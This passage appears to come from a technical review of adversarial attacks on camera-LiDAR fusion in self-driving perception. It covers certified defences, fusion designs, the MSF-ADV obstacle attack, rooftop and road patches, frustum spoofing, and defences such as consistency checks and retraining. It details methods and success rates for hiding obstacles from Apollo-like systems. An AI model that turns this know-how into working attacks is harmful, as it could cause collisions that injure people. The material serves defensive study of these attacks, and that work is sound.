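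Certificates can also cover a transformation of the whole cloud. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) applies random rotations to an object's point cloud and takes a vote on which part each point belongs to. A certified label holds for any rotation whose three angles have a combined size of up to 0.17, or about 10 degrees if the angles are in radians. The certificate assumes that the attacker moves points only by rotating the whole cloud.

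These limits don't suit attacks that add a new object to the scene. The object adds many points and hides some of the background, so smoothing over point positions doesn't apply. A limit on the number of changed points could apply in principle, but it would have to exceed the roughly 140 points that a large object returns at 20 m. A distant car may return only ten points, so an attacker allowed to change 140 could delete it from the scan, and no detector could then guarantee to find it.

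A tighter certificate could use the constraint that the new points must lie on one solid surface. Smoothing works for rotations because the defender can rotate the measured cloud again, whatever the attacker has already done. Randomly changing the shape of an unknown object is much harder, because the defender has only the points measured on it and can't tell where the rays would land on a different surface.

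The guarantees in *PointGuard* and *PointCert* cover only the label of a single object. A detector also has to find each object and fit a box around it, so a guaranteed label of "car" would not ensure that the box is in the right place. Certified methods that combine LiDAR with cameras can use the images as a second source of evidence, but a LiDAR-only certificate has to rely on the same points that the attacker's object has altered.

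## Camera and LiDAR fusion as a defence

A detector that uses only LiDAR must rely on the points the attacker has altered. A camera provides separate evidence about the same scene, and a shape that misleads a LiDAR detector may look ordinary in an image. Researchers therefore often recommend sensor fusion, which combines LiDAR with cameras or other sensors in one perception system. According to Cao, Wang and colleagues, this advice assumes that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once, so some fusion method could always rely on a sensor that still works.

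### The value of a second sensor

Suppose one attack hides an object from the LiDAR in 70% of frames, and another hides it from the camera in 70%. If the system reports every object that either sensor finds, the attacker succeeds only when both sensors miss the object. If the failures are independent, this happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of frames. A third sensor that also failed independently in 70% of frames would lower this to 34%.

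Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the sensors fail independently. If each sensor fails in 70 of 100 frames, both fail together in between 40 and 70 of them, so the attack's success rate could be anything from 40 to 70%. The rate is higher for distant objects, because they have fewer LiDAR points and fewer pixels. An attacker who optimises one object against both sensors deliberately makes the failures coincide, because the loss stays high in every frame where one sensor still finds the object. Such an attack is harder to optimise, because a single object has to satisfy two objectives.

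The result also depends on the fusion rule. If the system reports only objects that both sensors find, a failure in either sensor hides the object, and the attacker's success rate rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. However, this rule makes false obstacles harder to create than the lenient rule, which reports objects that either sensor finds.

### Where one sensor can overrule the other

Many systems have no explicit rule of this kind. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three common fusion designs.

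In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their final detections. Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving platform, do this with hand-written rules for matching and priority. One sensor can still dominate if the rules favour it. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier LiDAR-only attacks on Apollo succeeded because Apollo gives more weight to LiDAR results.

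A cascaded system uses the output of one sensor to select which data from the other to process. In Frustum-PointNet, an image detector draws a 2D box around each car. The system extends this box into space to form a frustum, a region that widens with distance, and a second network processes only the LiDAR points inside it. If the image detector misses a car, the second network never processes that car's points, even if they show the car clearly.

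In feature fusion, neural networks extract features from the camera and LiDAR data, and further layers combine them before detection. EPNet works this way, as do two separate models named BEVFusion, which first convert both sets of features to a common bird's-eye view. A related design, data-level fusion, attaches image features to the LiDAR points before detection.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues use a simplified network to show how an attack on one sensor affects fused features. The fused feature is c = w₁·a + w₂·b, where a is an image feature and b is a LiDAR feature. If an attack changes a by Δ, c changes by w₁·Δ, and everything computed from c changes too.

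For example, let w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, and suppose that a and b are both 1 for a car and 0 for an empty road. Random noise that changes a by 0.5 changes c by only 0.1. But an attacker who can lower a to −4 makes c zero, the value for an empty road, even though the LiDAR feature still indicates a car. Training sets the weights to suit ordinary data, so a low weight on the camera doesn't limit the harm from an image feature with an extreme value.

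This explains how the camera can be both less useful and more dangerous than the LiDAR. One of the BEVFusion models has a mAP of 0.333 with the camera alone, 0.576 with LiDAR alone and 0.664 with both. When Cheng, Choi and colleagues added random errors to one sensor's data at a time, errors in the LiDAR data did much more damage. Those tests measure how a detector copes with accidental faults, so they are weak evidence of how it would cope with an optimised change to the image.

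### Shape for the LiDAR, colour for the camera

In 2021, Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked Frustum-PointNet with a rooftop object whose shape targets the LiDAR network and whose colours target the image detector. They first optimised the shape using differentiable ray casting. They then fixed the shape and optimised one colour per vertex, blended smoothly across each triangle. To do this, they backpropagated gradients from the image detector to the colours through an image renderer with simulated sunlight.

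In a second paper, Abdelfattah and colleagues also tested EPNet, for which they optimised the object's shape and colours together, and used a plain grey sphere as a control. They used one object for all the cars in KITTI's training scenes and tested it on cars in other scenes. The table shows the percentage of previously detected cars that each object hid, and the bird's-eye-view AP for cars of moderate difficulty. Both measures require an IoU of 0.7.

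| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet, hidden | Frustum-PointNet, AP | EPNet, hidden | EPNet, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.1 | – | 88.8 |
| Grey sphere | 24.4% | 51.5 | 5.5% | 87.5 |
| Optimised shape | 34.2% | 37.8 | 5.9% | 87.0 |
| Optimised colours | 42.8% | 36.2 | 48.6% | 41.3 |
| Both | 55.6% | 23.5 | 63.2% | 25.6 |

The cascaded system, Frustum-PointNet, behaves as if either the shape attack or the colour attack is enough to hide a car. Assuming the two attacks work independently, together they would hide 0.342 × 0.428 = 15% of cars if both had to succeed, and 62% if one success were enough. The measured rate of 55.6% is much closer to 62%, so adding a sensor in this way gave the attacker another way to succeed.

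The sphere lowered Frustum-PointNet's AP by 34 points, more than half of the 62-point drop caused by the object with optimised shape and colours. Abdelfattah and colleagues think the detector is sensitive to any rooftop object because it trains on narrow regions that contain little except a car. It outputs a box for every proposed region, so some of the "hidden" cars still had a badly fitted box. The rows are not perfectly comparable because the shape-only test uses the true image boxes to select the LiDAR points, while the tests with optimised colours use the image detector's own boxes, including any errors.

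EPNet's results are the clearest evidence that feature fusion helps against attacks that change only an object's shape, but not against those that also change its colours. Optimising the shape alone hid 5.9% of cars from EPNet, hardly more than the sphere did. Tu and colleagues' rooftop object had hidden 32.3% from PointRCNN, a similar detector that uses LiDAR alone. On these figures, adding the camera reduced the success of shape-only attacks by about four fifths. Optimising the colours as well hid 63.2% of cars from EPNet, about twice as many as the rooftop object hid from PointRCNN.

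This comparison is rough, because Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm and allowed a larger object. Comparing the EPNet results with each other is more reliable, since the same group ran all four tests. But the gain from 48.6% to 63.2% doesn't come only from the LiDAR, because changing the shape also changes the object's outline and shading in the image.

### False cars in the distance

Tu, Li and colleagues ran a similar attack on MMF, a feature-fusion detector, and reached a similar conclusion, that adding images made the detector more vulnerable than using LiDAR alone. They gave each triangle of the object's mesh its own small texture and tested one object on 12,284 vehicles in KITTI and 77,818 in XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities. To attack one sensor at a time, they blocked the gradient to the other but still rendered the object for both, so the images and point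 clouds stayed consistent. Attacks optimised against only the LiDAR branch were very weak, while those against the image branch were much stronger.

The object could also make MMF report cars far away from it. MMF places image features in 3D, but a pixel gives only a direction, so the detector needs nearby LiDAR points to work out the distance. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a rooftop object 15 m away lies between two laser lines, one of which hits the object and the other a wall 50 m away. If the software matches the pixel with the wall, the object's misleading colours influence the detector's output at 50 m. An attack on LiDAR alone cannot cause this mismatch, because every LiDAR point comes with its own distance.

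### An obstacle that neither sensor reports

Cao, Wang and colleagues designed MSF-ADV for late fusion, where independence should help most. The adversarial object is an obstacle on the road, such as a traffic cone, and the attack changes only its shape, which affects both the image and the LiDAR points. The loss adds the confidences of the camera and LiDAR detectors, and an attack counts as successful only if both detectors miss the object. Any fusion rule that only combines their detections will then miss it too.

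They tested combinations of two LiDAR networks from Apollo with two image networks, one from Apollo and one from Autoware. In each of 100 KITTI scenes, they placed the object 7 m ahead, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h. The networks detected every object in its normal shape. The attack could move each vertex by up to 2 cm along each axis. It hid the cone and a bench in all 100 scenes and a toy car in 91 to 97. A toy car optimised for one pair of networks went undetected by the other pairs in about 75% of cases.

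The attack needed optimisation to work, since random noise of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm did little better, at 9%. The advantage of using gradients was much larger than Cao and colleagues had found against LiDAR alone, where chance could explain the difference. However, the genetic algorithm stopped after 2,000 candidates (40 generations of 50), which was probably too few to finish the search. Even so, the gradient attack reached the same loss in 133 steps, so it was about 15 times as efficient to that point.

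The attack also worked across a range of positions. When Cao, Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over many positions, the cone stayed hidden in about 96% of tests between 5 and 35 m, compared with about 80% without averaging. The sideways shifts were at most 10 cm, so these tests cover a car driving straight at the cone better than one approaching from another lane.

Reducing the limit from 2 cm to 1 cm lowered the success rate from 100% to 93%, and the rate was still 76% at 0.5 cm. These results come from rendered scans. A real LiDAR's distance errors are several times larger than 0.5 cm, so a real scan may not capture the most subtle shapes.

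### Physical and simulated tests of MSF-ADV

The full-size physical test covered only the LiDAR. Cao, Wang and colleagues drove past a printed 75 cm object and an ordinary box of the same size, and ran the scans through the LiDAR network of Apollo 2.5. The network detected the box in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial object in 1 of 108. They then lost access to the car and tested both sensors on a model road, with a cone printed at 1:6.67 scale, a 16-line LiDAR and a phone camera.

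At 20 positions on the model road, at least one sensor's network detected the normal cone 19 times and the adversarial cone twice. For an older LiDAR network, which the attack had not targeted, the figures were 16 and 3. The normal cone is a good control, because its detections show that the setup itself did not make cones undetectable. But enlarging the scan to road scale also enlarges its errors, so a 2 cm error on the model road becomes 13 cm, far more than the changes to the cone's shape in the main tests. The positions also correspond to only 3 to 3.5 m from a real car, which is too close for braking in most cases.

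MSF-ADV's simulated drives show the consequences of an attack better than single-frame tests do, because they include the tracker and planner. Apollo 5.0 drove along a one-lane road at 30 km/h towards either a normal cone or one that the attack had optimised on KITTI scenes. It stopped for the normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the adversarial cone in all 100. Neither sensor's network detected the adversarial cone in any frame, so late fusion gave no protection. The runs differed only slightly in timing and path, so they are strong evidence about one cone on one road but don't give a collision rate for other roads.

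### Attacking the camera alone

An attacker may not need to affect the LiDAR. Cheng, Choi and colleagues used printed patches to attack six fusion detectors that ranked near the top on nuScenes around 2022, and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Their attacker has full knowledge of the detector and uses gradients to choose the patch's colours.

Their method first maps which parts of the image matter. It optimises a disturbance p for the whole image, together with a mask M that controls how much of it appears at each pixel, and minimises

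(detection scores)² + λ·M²,

averaged over the detections and the pixels respectively. The second term removes the disturbance wherever it isn't worth its cost, so the mask stays high only in areas where a change lowers the scores.

The sensitive areas lay mainly on the objects for four of the models, but covered the whole scene, including empty road, for the two BEVFusion models. This led to two attacks. In the first, a patch of 2 by 2.5 m lies on the road 7 m ahead of a stationary car and is meant to hide everything nearby. In the second, a patch of 1 by 1 m on the back of a vehicle is meant to hide that vehicle. The table shows the mAP with and without the road patch, and the target vehicle's average confidence score with and without the patch on its back. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, is included for comparison.

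| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
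| BEVFormer | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch lowered the vehicle's average score below the detection threshold of 0.3 in every model. The fusion detectors' scores fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for BEVFormer, so the intact LiDAR data made only a modest difference. A flat print hardly changes a LiDAR scan, so a LiDAR-only detector would probably have found the vehicle. Fusing features therefore seems to have made these systems easier to fool with a printed patch than a LiDAR-only detector.

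Cheng, Choi and colleagues used one recorded scene for each attack, optimising the patch on the first half of the frames and testing it on the second half. The results therefore don't show that a patch would work at another junction or on another vehicle. The effect also depended on distance and patch size. In a separate test with a larger road patch, the attack on the PKU model was effective up to 9 m but had almost no effect at 10 m. On a simulated vehicle, a patch of 1 by 1 m still lowered DeepInteraction's score by 78% at 15 m, while one of 0.5 by 0.5 m lowered it by only 4%.

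For a physical test, the team photographed three people on a closed road with and without a printed road patch. The people stood where pedestrians had stood in 30 nuScenes frames, and the team replaced the front-camera images in those frames with the photographs while keeping the original LiDAR data. The patch lowered the average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The test shows that the patch still works when printed and photographed, but no LiDAR scanned the people or the patch.

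### Spoofing that agrees with the camera

Fusion appears to work much better against an attacker who injects LiDAR points without considering the camera. This attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues call naive spoofing, succeeded in under 1% of attempts against some fused systems because the false points appeared where the camera image showed no car. In a cascaded system, such points usually lie outside every frustum, so the LiDAR network never processes them.

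The frustum attack places false points in the same direction as a real vehicle but at a different distance. A 2D box in a camera image doesn't determine an object's distance. A car 1.8 m wide at 20 m fills the same horizontal angle as an object 0.9 m wide at 10 m or 2.7 m wide at 30 m. False points anywhere along the line of sight to the vehicle are therefore consistent with the camera's detection of a car.

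Frustum-PointNet detects only one object per frustum, so if its box moves to the false points, the box no longer covers the real car. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a translation, which can be as dangerous as hiding the car, for example if the false position is further away. Their threat model allows up to 200 false points. With the ray spacing used in earlier examples, the back of a car 40 m away returns fewer than 75 points, so the false points can outnumber the real ones.

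Three LiDAR-only detectors and five fused systems, including EPNet and Apollo, were all significantly vulnerable in tests covering more than 75 million simulated attack scenarios. The attacker needs to know only the target's approximate position and doesn't need access to the detector. Points scattered at random worked about as well as points copied from the outline of a real car, so the attack depends less on precise equipment. In simulated drives, a sequence of consistent false points also misled Apollo's tracking and control.

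Fusion did make this attack harder. Placing points anywhere on the road is no longer enough, and the attacker has to track the direction of a real vehicle as seen from the victim's car. This is probably little extra work for someone who can already aim a laser at a moving sensor.

### Checking the sensors against each other

A consistency check looks for disagreement between the sensors instead of simply merging their data. Hallyburton and colleagues describe one such check, LIFE, which matches camera detections with LiDAR detections, compares distinctive image points with the LiDAR's depth measurements, and uses learned predictions to judge whether each sensor's data are plausible. Its developers tested it against naive spoofing. The frustum attack evades such checks because the camera and LiDAR detections still place the car at the same position in the image.

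MSF-ADV evades checks that compare camera and LiDAR detections when neither sensor's detector reports the cone, because the two then agree. Such a check has the best chance against a camera-only patch, since a separate LiDAR detector should still find the vehicle that the fused detector misses. It might also expose some mirror attacks, for which *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) discusses fusion as one of several possible defences.

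Cameras and LiDAR sometimes disagree even without an attack, which limits how strict the check can be. In the full-size MSF-ADV test, Apollo's LiDAR network missed a plain box in 15 of 99 frames. If a camera had found the box every time, a check on single frames would have raised a false alarm in those 15 frames, an average of more than one a second at ten scans a second. Requiring the disagreement to last for several frames would reduce false alarms but delay the response to an attack.

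The system also needs a rule for responding to an alarm. Cheng, Choi and colleagues point out that inconsistency between the sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong. The cautious response is to treat an obstacle as real if either sensor reports it, but an attacker could then stop the car by making one sensor report a false obstacle.

### Retraining fused detectors

Tu, Li and colleagues retrained MMF with adversarial training, updating a single adversarial object throughout to save computation. They also added feature-denoising layers, which smooth out disturbances in the network's internal features. Together, these changes made MMF significantly better at detecting cars that carried the object. The false cars in the distance were much harder to prevent, because they also result from matching pixels with the wrong LiDAR points, which retraining doesn't correct.

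MSF-ADV was harder to defend against. Cao, Wang and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of Autoware's image network, which lowered the attack's success rate with a bench from 100% to 69%. Adversarial training with two attack steps per update lowered it only to 95%, perhaps because two steps are too few to produce a harmful shape. Retraining PIXOR against rooftop objects had worked far better, but Apollo's training data are not public, so the team could retrain only the camera network.

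They also tested four methods that alter the input and need no retraining. Median smoothing worked best, lowering the attack's success rate for the cone to 66% with no loss of normal detections. The attacker did not optimise through the smoothing, and the team expects adaptive attacks to defeat all four methods.

Changing the image network may also help against patches on the road. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. Cheng, Choi and colleagues retrained the MIT version with ResNet50, whose filters cover small neighbourhoods, and the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. This suggests that a road patch would do less damage, though the evidence comes from a sensitivity map rather than a repeat of the attack. A patch on the vehicle itself would probably still work, since such patches worked against other detectors that use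 ResNet.

### Certificates for two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) left certified defences out of their tests because the existing guarantees covered only small digital changes to images. Later methods, including MMCert and COMMIT, extend certified guarantees to models that use more than one sensor.

Such a guarantee can come from voting over random samples, the idea behind *PointGuard*. The defender repeatedly draws a few pixels from the image and a few points from the scan, makes a prediction from each pair of samples, and takes the majority vote. Suppose that, after an attack, 80% of the image samples contain no changed pixels and 80% of the LiDAR samples contain no changed points. Because the defender draws the two samples independently, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs are clean. The attacker can then influence at most 36% of the votes, so the correct answer still wins if it would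 have received more than 86% of them without the attack. If the attacker had changed only one sensor's data, more than 70% would have been enough.

This calculation also multiplies two probabilities, but they are independent because of the defender's own random draws, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker optimises one object for both sensors. As with LiDAR-only certificates, a large object near the car changes too much of the data, so few samples would be clean. The defender can draw smaller samples, but the model then has less evidence for each prediction, and its top prediction may get less than 86% of the votes even on a normal scene.

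### Radar and further viewpoints

Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car. They tested neither, and they note that an object's shape can affect radar too. Extra viewpoints might help most if they are far apart. MSF-ADV still worked despite large changes in distance, so a second sensor close to the first would probably add little, but the tests did not include views from well to the side.

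*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests five camera-radar fusion designs against eight kinds of disturbance to the images and three to the radar points. Even moderate disturbances to the images caused severe losses in object detection and distance estimation, although the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar points had a smaller effect, particularly on object detection.

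The smaller effect may mean that radar is harder to disturb, or only that these detectors rely on it less. Either way, the unaffected radar did not make up for the disturbed camera. The study recommends that fusion systems estimate each sensor's current reliability and weight its input accordingly. An attacker who knows the detector could also target that estimate, so a test of such a system would have to attack the estimate too.
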